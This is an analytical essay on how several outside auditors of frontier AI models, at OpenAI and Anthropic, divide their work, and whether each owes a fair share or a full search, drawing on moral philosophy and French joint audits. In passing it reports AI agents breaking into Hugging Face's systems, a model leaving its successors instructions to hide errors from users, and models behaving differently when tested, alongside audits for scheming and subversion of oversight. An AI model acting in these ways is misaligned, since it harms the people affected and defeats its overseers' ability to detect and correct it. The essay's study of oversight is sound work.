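# Fair shares and full duties among several auditors of one AI model

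## Who audits a frontier model and how the work is divided

In an outside audit of a frontier AI model, people who do not work for the developer examine the model or the safety practices around it. Frontier models are the most capable systems of their day, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The auditors, whom the companies mostly call evaluators or assessors, look for hazards, which are properties of a model or its safeguards that could cause serious harm once the model is in use. A miss is an audit that fails to report a hazard that was present. For some years, auditors usually ran a round of tests shortly before release. Since the autumn of 2026 they have also worked inside the companies, sometimes with several organisations there at once, each on its own terms.

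When several auditors examine one model, each could have a full duty, which means searching as carefully as it would have to if nobody else were looking. Or each could have a fair-share duty, which means doing only the part that would be enough if every other auditor did theirs. The choice is an old one in moral philosophy and in the auditing of company accounts. The discussion of AI should start with the audit agreements, because they set who examines what before anyone starts searching.

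METR, Transluce and SecureBio are nonprofits. The first two study how advanced models behave, and SecureBio works on biological risk. Goodfire is a company that analyses what happens inside a model as it runs, and Accenture is a large consultancy. Apollo Research is best known for its tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The US and British governments have their own testers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both work with developers under voluntary agreements, which OpenAI was among the first to sign, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

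Auditors also do different kinds of work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes independent evaluations, in which outsiders apply their own methods to a danger such as cyberattacks, from expert probing, in which specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and score how much it would help a novice. It also describes methodology reviews, in which outsiders assess tests that OpenAI ran itself. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tested whether a malicious person could retrain it into something dangerous. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI asked them to criticise the method and results, and changed the procedure after their comments. An organisation can therefore be listed as one of a model's outside assessors without having searched the model for hazards.

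### Tests before release, and assessment inside the company

In a pre-deployment test, the developer gives the auditor access to a nearly finished model, and the auditor tests it for an agreed set of dangers. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British institutes under their earlier names, tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined its biological capabilities, cyber capabilities, software and AI development capabilities, and the strength of its safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two published one report. This is close to what company auditors call a joint audit, in which separate firms sign one report. Apollo's work on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 had a narrower scope (the questions, systems and period an auditor agrees to examine). According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, the team tested for strategic deception,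 scheming and sabotage, and compared the model with recent OpenAI models and with pre-release checkpoints, which are copies saved during a model's development.

OpenAI has supplied early checkpoints, versions with fewer safety measures, and in several cases the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) for tests of this kind. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025, an auditor needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and the outputs of unreleased models counted as OpenAI's confidential information.

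In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. It adds that some of the gravest risks may appear while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many depend not only on the model but equally on the company's procedures, such as whether monitors cover every deployment and how staff respond to an alarm. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it offers the service it recommends, but its points about internal use and company procedures are hard to dispute.

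METR had already moved some way in this direction. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information on how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company rather than a particular model, and it designed the exercise to be repeated regardless of when models were released. The companies still approved which non-public facts could appear. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts that after the Hugging Face breach, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit went into OpenAI, at first for two days and for six in total. They had so much material that they handed a large part of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated well below that of human researchers.

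An embedded assessment stretches such a visit to weeks or months, with access to training records, monitoring systems and staff.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get employee-like access to the company's systems. Later that month, OpenAI named four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One principle was that the company would have time to fix findings before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The first phase covers alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend, and the safeguards on models during training and internal use. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes long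 passages of the announcement alongside the assessors' own statements on his blog, thezvi.

Apollo has the widest remit on paper. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI and ask whether models try to subvert the means by which people align and control them or their successors. The questions go back to Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), which sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence:

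- training did not reward subversion;
- strong tests find no propensity for it;
- no model attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind an attempt would come to light.

To check these claims, Apollo may use relevant code and datasets, query intermediate checkpoints, and read the results of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* also reports that access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property, but not because it would look bad.

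Apollo may hold substantive discussions only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised, and if anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI first. It may publish what it hears in these discussions only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. The pilot will produce two reports, and OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence from them, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In exchange, Apollo may publicly explain what conditions it worked under and which questions it could not assess, a right it calls meta-transparency.

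METR's first assignment is to look for misaligned behaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run, and it sets its own priorities within those limits. METR had asked for more in its October proposal, which included a broad survey of misalignment and an analysis of internal incidents, with Hugging Face as the example. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". OpenAI and METR have reached a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, of the monitors themselves, but have not yet settled its scope.

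According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks from early December auditing the evaluations OpenAI uses to check models for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task). They get access to a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, along with raw chains of thought, many transcripts and the safety-case documents, in which a developer argues that a model is safe. Transluce takes no payment beyond the cost of computing and equipment. OpenAI vets the staff and decides on any request for further access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

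OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information from its final report, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete text. Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Goodfire's role differs from that of the other firms. It will analyse models from the inside during training to find and correct faults. The "primary audience" for this work is OpenAI's own staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz compared this to contract work, which seems fair. Helping a developer repair a training run is useful, but it leaves the helper badly placed to judge the result.

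Within three weeks, the scope of Apollo's assessment was in dispute. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote in early December that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as part of one model's training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented an opening offer made during ongoing talks. He said the evaluators had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side has named a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders cannot tell how much access OpenAI would actually allow.

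### Where the scopes meet and what falls outside them

The following map combines the published scopes. It shows the work planned in the agreements, and Apollo's entries may shrink depending on the outcome of the December dispute.

| Question | Who examines it |
|---|---|
| Did training reward a model for working against its developer? | Apollo; METR within one run; Goodfire while it debugs training |
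| Can tests bring such behaviour out? | Apollo and METR with their own experiments; Transluce by reviewing OpenAI's tests |
| Did a model attempt it during use inside OpenAI? | Apollo |
| Would the safeguards notice? | Apollo; METR within one run, and more broadly if the second assessment goes ahead |
| How do test results affect the decision to release a model? | Nobody in this phase; Transluce perhaps in early 2027 |
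| Does OpenAI follow its own safety practices and commitments? | Nobody |

The auditors' work overlaps most on reinforcement learning. Chen's description of what the evaluators have matches the run that OpenAI assigned to METR. If it is the same run, narrowing Apollo's scope would leave both organisations examining it. This redundancy has some value, since one auditor may catch what the other misses. But both would depend on OpenAI's monitoring records, so both could overlook a behaviour that left no trace in them, which engineers would call a common-cause miss. Having both examine the largest run would also take attention away from other runs and from internal use, which only Apollo was to examine.

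Transluce will judge whether OpenAI's tests for deception are any good, and Apollo needs an answer to much the same question before it can say that strong tests find no propensity for subversion. Apollo could adopt Transluce's verdict instead of doing its own check, which is called reliance. Transluce's six-week project may well finish in time for Apollo to draw on it in its four-month one, but the confidentiality terms might not let the two teams talk.

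The last row of the table has drawn the sharpest criticism. Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, calls checking a company's adherence to its own practices the primary function of an embedded evaluator, and none of the four assessors has that job. They are also unlikely to discover by accident whether OpenAI follows its practices. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff.

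None of the four auditors will test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a network. That gap may matter less because CAISI and SecureBio have tested OpenAI's models for these dangers under separate arrangements. But no auditor is responsible for checking whether the gaps in one programme are covered elsewhere. OpenAI negotiated each scope separately with one organisation. Mikita Balesni, who left OpenAI's safety staff this autumn, remembered outside auditors bargaining over "small improvements to access and scope". Company audits have a lead auditor, who answers for the whole audit, including work done by others, and there is a proposal to create the same role for AI. For now, OpenAI is best placed to see the gaps because it signed all four agreements.

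### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic gives its auditors different levels of access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR and named SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators. It was also in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Its stated aim was to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

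CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, evaluators at the lowest level of access, such as SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and may publish without approval. Only METR has the highest level. Anthropic cannot block METR's reports and may ask only for the removal of narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may then describe the kind of material removed and say whether it thinks the removal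 was justified.

These terms are much different from those METR had before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments, but readers still had to take into account that Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review.

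Redactions can still remove important findings from an auditor's published report. METR used deep access to investigate how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, and found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. METR said the published version left out some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk, and thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had removed the analysis of what might slow the acceleration.

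The two companies therefore have opposite weaknesses. METR's remit at Anthropic covers models, safety practices and risk management, including the question that nobody covers at OpenAI, but no other auditor there has enough access to catch what METR misses. OpenAI has more auditors, but each sees less. METR also works at both companies, so a flaw in its methods could make it miss the same problem at both. These arrangements rest on contracts and voluntary pledges, because laws on AI auditors are few and new.

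### Two ways to share a search

A share of an audit can mean two things that are easy to confuse. It can be a part of what is being audited, as when one auditor examines a training run, another the company's tests, and a third its internal incidents. It can also be a part of the effort spent on the same material, as when three teams examine the same run and each does a third of the work.

According to UA.News, OpenAI found during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol that the model had begun leaving instructions that advised its successors to hide errors from users. Suppose that three auditors are looking for one hazard of this kind, and that an auditor who searches with full care in the place where the hazard lies finds it with probability 0.6.

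If the three auditors divide the work, only one of them examines the part of the model that contains the hazard, and the chance of finding it is 0.6. This assumes that their scopes together cover the whole model. If there is a one-in-four chance that the hazard lies outside every scope, the chance of finding it falls to 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45, even if all three work carefully.

If all three auditors search the whole territory with full care, the probability that they all miss the hazard is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so the chance of discovery rises to 0.936. This assumes that one auditor's miss doesn't make the others more likely to miss it too. If the auditors share tools or evidence, the chance of discovery may be much lower.

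The auditors can also share the effort, each doing a third of a full search over the same ground. If the three thirds together are exactly as good as one full search, they find the hazard with probability 0.6. Each third alone then finds it with probability *q*, where (1 − *q*)³ = 0.4, so *q* is about 0.26. If one auditor does nothing and the others do not make up for it, the work left undone is called slack, and the chance of finding the hazard falls to about 0.46.

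Dividing the territory and dividing the effort therefore each take one full search in total and give the same protection when everything goes to plan. Reaching the 0.936 takes three full searches. The two divided arrangements fail in different ways. If the auditors divide the territory, they can leave a gap between their scopes that may be no auditor's fault, but a miss inside a scope points to the one auditor who had it. Dividing the effort leaves no gaps on the ground they cover, but it is hard to tell whether an auditor has done too little, because any of the three could have found what all of them missed.

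A small scope therefore doesn't excuse an auditor from searching thoroughly. Transluce has only part of the audit of OpenAI, but it is the only auditor directly assigned to the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can owe those tests as much care as it would if it were the only auditor, while owing nothing on the training run that METR is reviewing.

But an auditor owes effort, not success. Nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet, so developers and auditors have to rely on proxies, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges. In the example, an auditor who does everything right still misses four hazards in ten, so a miss alone doesn't prove neglect. How the auditor searched is better evidence. OpenAI reports that when CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent in 2025, its team found two security flaws and at first thought them useless to an attacker. The team kept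 investigating, combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and produced an attack that worked about half the time. If the team had stopped at its first conclusion, it would have covered the same scope but missed the hazard.

Effort also has to fit the time and access available. Three people with six days and a large volume of transcripts cannot search as a resident team would, and the investigators of the Hugging Face breach said plainly how much they had left to AI agents. Such disclosure is part of an auditor's duty, because readers learn little from a clean report, one that found no hazard within its scope, unless they know what the scope was and how hard the auditor looked. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers think the limits on Apollo's access could keep it from any definitive finding.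 If Apollo reports that it could not reach one, its report would not be clean and should not count towards the number of auditors who have passed the model.

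## The moral arguments for a fair share and for a full duty

An auditor with a small scope can still owe a thorough search within it. It is harder to say what that auditor owes when another leaves some of its work undone. Moral philosophers have argued about this kind of question since the 1970s, mostly using cases about famine relief, refugees and children drowning in ponds. They call people who do their part compliers, and they disagree about whether compliers must also do what others have left undone.

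Suppose three equally capable auditors, Alpha, Beta and Gamma, agree that a model needs 300 hours of searching and that each will do 100. Alpha and Beta do theirs, but Gamma stops after 40 for no good reason. The other two find out a week before release, while they still have access to the model and staff who could do more. Who owes the missing 60 hours?

On every view in the debate, Gamma owes the remaining 60 hours of work. The disagreement is about what Alpha and Beta should do if Gamma won't finish the work and the developer won't postpone the release until somebody does. They could do 30 more hours each, one of them could do all 60, or both could stop, on the grounds that they have done what they promised.

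### Singer's case for doing more

Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, gave the classic argument for doing more. He argued that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even though it will ruin their clothes. If other people are standing around the pond doing nothing, the passer-by may feel less guilty about walking on, but Singer thinks it is no more acceptable.

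Singer wrote during a refugee crisis in East Bengal and expected donors to object that they owed only a share. They might argue that the refugees would have enough if everyone in similar circumstances gave £5, and that nobody has a reason to give more than anyone else in the same position, so nobody owes more than £5. Singer accepts the premises but points out that the first is hypothetical. It follows only that each donor would owe £5 if everyone else gave £5, which is not the case.

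The same reply applies to Alpha. Its 100 hours were enough assuming Beta and Gamma would each do 100 too. Gamma didn't, so Alpha can't use that assumption to justify stopping. Alpha and Beta owe the missing hours unless doing them would require a sacrifice comparable to the harm the work might prevent. A few days of staff time is a small sacrifice if the hazard could kill people.

This reasoning could lead to waste, because everyone who hears of a shortfall might try to make up all of it. Singer answers that this can happen only when people act at about the same time and don't expect each other to act. Those who give later know how much is still needed and owe no more than that. If Alpha has already committed to the 60 hours, Beta owes none of them. But this works only if the two can talk, and confidentiality terms like those in OpenAI's agreements could prevent that. Each might then do all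 60 hours without knowing about the other.

### Murphy and Miller on the limits of a share

Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, thinks the trouble with utilitarianism is that it is unfair to people who comply with it when others don't. Murphy sees helping others as a collective undertaking in which each person owes the share they would owe if everyone complied, and other people's failures cannot raise that share. On this view, Alpha and Beta owe nothing beyond their 100 hours, and Gamma is at fault if the release goes ahead with 60 hours missing.

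Even so, Alpha might have to change how it uses its hours. Kugelberg and Stemplowska explain in *Partial Compliance Theory* that, on a fair-share view, other people's failures may require compliers to act differently, as long as they don't bear more than their share of the burden. If Alpha had learned of Gamma's shortfall with 20 of its own hours left, it might have had to spend them on the most dangerous part of what Gamma skipped.

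The first of two objections to fixing the shares in this way is that somebody has to choose when to fix them. If ten adults arrive at a pond one after another, every choice of moment looks arbitrary. Auditors can answer this objection better than passers-by can, because their agreements are dated.

The other objection is more serious. Stemplowska (2019), in *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share*, imagines ten adults beside a lake in which ten children are drowning, so that a fair share is one child each. One adult saves all ten without noticeable hardship. If shares were fixed, the other nine adults would each still have a duty to save a child, though no children are left to save. It is more sensible to say that their duties have ended because nobody needs saving. But if a person's duty can shrink when others do more, it is hard to see why it can't grow when they do less.

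A defender of Murphy could reply that a fair share is a ceiling, so it can fall but never rise. This is consistent, but the case for the ceiling then rests entirely on the unfairness of asking compliers for more. Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, describes two passers-by, Jane and John, who come upon two drowning children, and John refuses to help. Horton reads Murphy as holding that Jane may save one child and leave the other, even if the second rescue would burden her very little, and calls this highly counter-intuitive. Unfairness to Jane is a weak reason to let a child drown. Kugelberg and Stemplowska read Murphy less strictly, as allowing that the principle may not apply in some special emergencies, though it would in repeated ones. Auditors examine one model after another, so this exception would probably not help them much.

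David Miller's *Taking up the slack?* (2013) starts from a situation just like the 100-hour case. Several agents can avert a harm together and divide the responsibility fairly, and each knows its share, but some choose to shirk. Miller argues that responsibility for the undone part stays with the shirkers. As Kugelberg and Stemplowska put the argument, a shirker, unlike a fallen tree that blocks a rescuer's path, is a moral agent, so it would be wrong to shift the shirker's burden to the people who complied.

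Miller thinks Alpha and Beta still have a humanitarian obligation to help, but not a duty of justice, which is the kind that others may enforce. Owen (2018) explains that the victims can therefore complain primarily about the shirkers, and secondarily about compliers who could have helped without an unreasonable burden. In the audit, a regulator could penalise Gamma for the missing 60 hours but not Alpha or Beta for stopping at 100. Miller makes an exception for a real team that has taken on a task together, whose members may have a duty of justice to cover for one another. Auditors who sign a joint report might count as such a team.

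The trouble with Miller's argument is that two parties can be responsible for the same thing. We don't usually think that a wrongdoer's guilt excuses everyone else from helping the victim. Stemplowska points out that bystanders can have a duty to help children orphaned by murder, just as they can have a duty to help children orphaned by a natural disaster. So Gamma can remain fully responsible for its 60 hours while Alpha and Beta also have a duty to see that somebody does them.

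### How much unfairness counts

Horton agrees with Murphy that compliers have a real grievance. Murphy hesitated to call the extra demand unfair in the ordinary sense, because it falls on everyone alike. Horton replies with the example of a prison warden who promises extra rations for a month's extra work, then demands a second month when the first is up. The warden has treated the prisoners unfairly even if they all get the same treatment. But unfairness comes in degrees. Jane's objection to saving the second child is weak because the rescue demands little of her, and it could become decisive if the sacrifice were great enough, even with a life at stake. By the same reasoning, Alpha should work another 30 hours to look for a serious hazard, though it might be entitled to refuse if the work would bankrupt it.

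Stemplowska gives unfairness less weight. She argues that when someone is in dire need, the only good defence against a duty to help is that the burden would be unreasonable, and that unfairness alone can't make an otherwise reasonable burden unreasonable. Suppose Gamma had stopped at 40 hours because its whole staff fell ill, and that everyone would then expect Alpha to do 30 more. Those 30 hours take Alpha the same effort when Gamma is merely lazy, so the burden is still reasonable.

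Unlike Miller, Stemplowska also thinks that others may enforce the duty. Even a shirker may sometimes force a complier to help the victims, if the shirker isn't going to help them itself. The complier must not resist, because it owes the victims this help, but the shirker still wrongs the complier. If Gamma shirked and forced Alpha to do the extra work, Alpha could claim compensation from Gamma for both the work and the coercion. This result is odd, but it follows if we separate what Alpha owes the public from what Gamma owes Alpha.

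Anja Karnein bases her defence of slack-taking on separating what a complier owes to people in need from its relations with the other duty-bearers. Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, is inclined to agree with Karnein that unfairness does not weigh against the duty to take up slack, but counts towards what the shirkers may owe in compensation. Horton, by contrast, would weigh the unfairness against the need. Suppose Alpha would have to work up to 80 extra hours if Gamma's staff were ill. On Karnein's view, the limit is still 80 if Gamma shirks, while on Horton's it could be lower.

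Finley holds that compliers must take up at least some of the slack a shirker leaves, but deliberately leaves open how much. Murphy and Miller blame the unfairness on the moral principle that requires Alpha to do more, whereas Finley blames Gamma. In Finley's view, Gamma's shirking wrongs both the people it should have protected and the auditors who have to work longer.

An auditor is guilty of dumping work on the others only if it had a fair opportunity to do its part. If the developer cut off Gamma's access after 40 hours, Gamma did nothing wrong by stopping, and the other two should direct their complaint at the developer. The auditors therefore need to know both why an audit fell short and by how much.

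Finley's account is the most useful one for auditors, because it lets the public demand the work from Alpha without letting Gamma off.

### Where auditors differ from rescuers

Auditors choose their role and sign an agreement, unlike bystanders who happen to meet at a pond, and this makes Gamma's position worse. A rescuer usually has some freedom to choose whom to help. In Finley's example, Italy is rescuing migrants at sea and Bulgaria is rescuing them on land. If France does its share by joining Bulgaria, Italy can't complain that France should have chosen Italy. An organisation that had promised nothing could give a similar defence for spending 60 hours on another developer's more dangerous model, but Gamma had promised its 60 hours to this audit.

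The agreement also limits what Alpha can do, and Alpha can't have a duty to search material that the developer won't let it see. It can still tell the developer about the gap, ask for access, and state in its own report that 60 hours of the planned search were not done. Disclosure requires almost no sacrifice from Alpha, so Horton's objection from unfairness is hardly a reason against it, and Murphy's ceiling barely applies. If a confidentiality clause forbids Alpha to mention Gamma, Alpha can at least decline to describe the audit as complete.

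Doing the missing work is more controversial, because not every shared task creates a duty to cover for others. Stemplowska doubts that lecturers must mark the exams a colleague has neglected, or that parents must do each other's share of tidying up after a school event. The defence of taking up the slack applies to cases of dire need. A gap in tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons resembles the case of the drowning child, but a gap in tests of whether it flatters its users is usually more like the unmarked exams, and Alpha could reasonably report that gap without doing the missing tests.

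The auditors' duties also depend on what kind of group they form. *Filling Collective Duty Gaps* distinguishes group agents, such as airlines, which have their own procedures for making decisions, from mere collections of people, such as polluters. According to the article, only members of a group agent can literally take up one another's slack. A person in a mere collection may have a demanding duty, but it is that person's own duty, not someone else's share of a larger one. The American and British institutes that published a joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet came closer to being a group agent than OpenAI's four assessors, who each negotiated separately. If Apollo had to do more because METR did less, the reason would be Apollo's own commitments and the danger to the public.

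Schroeder proposes that groups, rather than individuals, hold duties such as beneficence, which leave people some choice in how they help. This would explain how auditors could together owe the public a complete search while each has some choice about its part. But a group's duty protects nobody until it gives some member a reason to act. *Filling Collective Duty Gaps* warns against assuming that a group's duty always gives its members such a reason, since what is true of a group may not be true of its members, just as a ten-metre wall is not made of ten-metre bricks.

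Philosophers usually assume that people who do their share can see who isn't doing theirs, but auditors rarely can. They may learn of a shortfall only when the reports come out, if then, and Alpha can't be blamed for not filling a gap it couldn't have known about. But ignorance is a weaker excuse for people who helped to create it. As Stemplowska reports, David Owen argues that members of a community who fail to set up a way of enforcing fair shares may have to do more than their own. Before they start, auditors could ask for a right to see one another's hours and methods. The argument has less force where the developer dictates the terms, since the auditors can't set up such an exchange on their own.

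### Why hours don't add up like donations

Unlike a relief fund, which can reach the point at which the refugees have enough, a search has no point at which enough has been done. The earlier assumption was that a full search finds a particular hazard with probability 0.6. If that search takes 300 hours and every hour is equally useful, the chance of finding the hazard in *h* hours is 1 − 0.4^(*h*/300).

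Without Gamma's 60 hours, the auditors do 240 hours and the chance is 0.52. Making up the shortfall brings it back to 0.60. Another 60 hours, which nobody promised, would raise it to 0.67, a gain nearly as large as the one from making up the hours Gamma owed.

Singer's donors can stop when the need is met, but Alpha and Beta reach no such point at 300 hours. If the only question were whether another hour would do more good than the auditors would give up by working it, they might have to go well beyond the plan. The 300-hour figure is a judgement about how much searching is enough, and the auditors' shares are only as good as that judgement. Three auditors who each do 100 hours have not met a full duty if a careful auditor working alone would have done 500.

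Where the auditors spend their hours also matters. Suppose they have divided the model into three parts, and an auditor who spends 100 hours on any part would find a hazard there with probability 0.6. Gamma spends 40 hours on its part, so it finds a hazard there with probability 0.31. Alpha and Beta can't raise that probability by working longer on their own parts. If they make up for Gamma's shortfall, they have to do it by auditing Gamma's part.

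If Beta finds the hazard on its first day and the developer fixes it, the other auditors no longer have to search for it, just as nobody has to rescue a child who is already on the shore. They may still have to look for other hazards, since finding one doesn't show that it was the only one. Beta's success also doesn't excuse Gamma for stopping at 40 hours, because Gamma didn't know then that somebody else would find the hazard.

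### "The others would have caught it"

Now suppose that a hazard is obvious in the monitoring records, so any of the three auditors would have found it by reading them. None of them reads the records, and after the release each explains that it expected the others to catch the hazard.

Any one of the auditors could have prevented the harm alone, so none can say that its own failure made no difference. Each might still claim that it was reasonable to expect the others to look. Finley distinguishes expecting people to do something because they ought to from expecting it because we predict that they will. A prediction that Beta will work hard doesn't reduce the share that Alpha ought to do. Otherwise, as the philosopher L. J. Cohen feared, anyone with conscientious colleagues could leave the work to them. Good evidence that Beta has actually read the records may reduce Alpha's share, because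 Alpha is then relying on a finding rather than a prediction.

The three auditors don't divide the moral blame among themselves either, though compensation may have to be divided. Finley concludes that when several rescuers each leave children to drown, each rescuer wrongs the children they could have saved. The amount of wrongdoing can grow with the number of people who fail to act.

In other cases, an auditor can truthfully say that its own effort would not have reduced another auditor's burden. Finley imagines six drowning children and three swimmers, each of whom can save two easily and three at most. One swimmer saves three while Smith and Jones do nothing. Jones argues that she added nothing to the first swimmer's burden, because if she alone had helped, each of them would have saved three. Smith can say the same. Together they imposed an extra rescue on the first swimmer, but neither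 could have prevented it alone.

Finley answers this with an idea from Alvin Goldman's work on voting. Everyone who votes for the winning candidate contributes to the victory, even if no single vote decides it. Smith and Jones contribute to the extra burden in the same way. Finley adds that they are to blame only if they had a fair opportunity to respond to the reasons for helping and failed to take it.

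A second example shows why willingness matters. A poisoned person needs an antidote made from two ingredients, and Smith and Jones have one each. If Jones offers hers and pleads with Smith, who refuses, only Smith is responsible for the death. If neither offers anything, both are responsible, although neither could have saved the victim alone.

Two auditors could easily be in this position if Alpha holds transcripts that look suspicious only beside training records that Beta holds. Alpha has done its part if it offers to compare them and Beta refuses, but if it never asks, it can't excuse itself later by saying that Beta would have refused. The objection that Alpha could not have prevented the harm has some force when it comes to damages. But Alpha's duty was to search properly, and it could have made the offer whatever Beta said.

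### The problem of many hands

Sometimes a hazard gets through even though every auditor searched its own scope carefully, because the hazard lay between those scopes. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, in which many people contribute to a harm and none of them seems to have done enough wrong to be held responsible for it.

*Filling Collective Duty Gaps* begins with an Air New Zealand jet that crashed into Mount Erebus in Antarctica in 1979, killing 257 people. The jet was on the wrong flight path, a mistake that a Royal Commission attributed less to the people who made it than to the airline's incompetent administrative procedures. Somebody ought to repair a harm like this, but it is hard to say which individuals must if each acted reasonably on the information they had.

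One reply is to look harder for individual mistakes. Somebody may have prepared their part carelessly or should have checked on a colleague, or the group may have what the article calls steering members, to whom its duties directly apply. This reply will often work for audits, because the developer is a party to every agreement and so is the obvious one to ask about a gap between the audits' scopes. But the reply fails when nobody could reasonably have foreseen the gap.

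Another reply is to hold everyone accountable for what they do together. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that a person who intentionally takes part in a joint wrong is accountable for the harm, regardless of how much difference they made. The article objects that a shared intention is too weak a connection. Two people on opposite sides of the world might both intend to join a socialist revolution with anyone else who has the same intention. If one of them hurts somebody, that doesn't give the other a duty to repair the injury. For the same reason, auditing the same model shouldn't make METR answerable for everything Transluce does.

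The article's own solution is based on the commitments people make to others, which can give them a duty to help repair a harm even if they aren't to blame for it. An auditor that has publicly committed to helping keep a model safe might therefore have to join a new search after a hazard is missed because no auditor's scope covered it, even if its own first search was faultless. According to the article, however, such duties won't fall on everyone involved and may not add up to a complete remedy.

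Preventing the gap would be better. In *The Responsibility to Protect Human Rights*, Miller (2007) compares states that might intervene in a humanitarian disaster with passers-by who see someone collapse in the street. Studies have found that the more potential helpers there are, the less likely anyone is to step in. People take others' inaction as a sign that the problem is minor or that doing nothing is normal, and if the person died, no one in particular would have to answer for it.

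Miller suggests that a police officer could arrive and give each bystander a task, or that the bystanders could share a norm that picks out who must take the lead. A lead auditor could assign tasks to the other auditors in the same way. Alternatively, a norm might require whoever first notices a gap to report it and keep pressing until some organisation agrees to examine it. The norm would be easier to adopt because it needs no new role, but it wouldn't help with gaps that nobody notices. A lead auditor could look for those, provided that the others accept its authority and the developer lets it see every auditor's scope.

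## How company auditing assigns responsibility among several auditors

Company audits have long used a lead auditor to look for gaps between other auditors' scopes. A large company may own dozens of subsidiaries, and several audit firms may examine them, but investors want one opinion on the accounts as a whole. The auditor who gives that opinion has to judge whether the accounts contain material misstatements, which are errors or fraud large enough to mislead the people who rely on them. Regulators have had to decide who may give the opinion, how much of the evidence that auditor must gather directly, and who has to act when part of the work is missing.

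### Two auditors and one opinion in France

France has required listed companies to have at least two auditors since 1966, according to H3C's *Joint Audit in France* (2022), a note by the country's audit regulator. The current rules are in CNCC's *NEP-100. Audit des comptes réalisé par plusieurs commissaires aux comptes* (2023), a professional standard for joint audits. Each audit firm has to study the company independently, assess where the accounts as a whole might be materially wrong, and decide how large an error would matter. The firms then agree on one plan and divide the tests between them.

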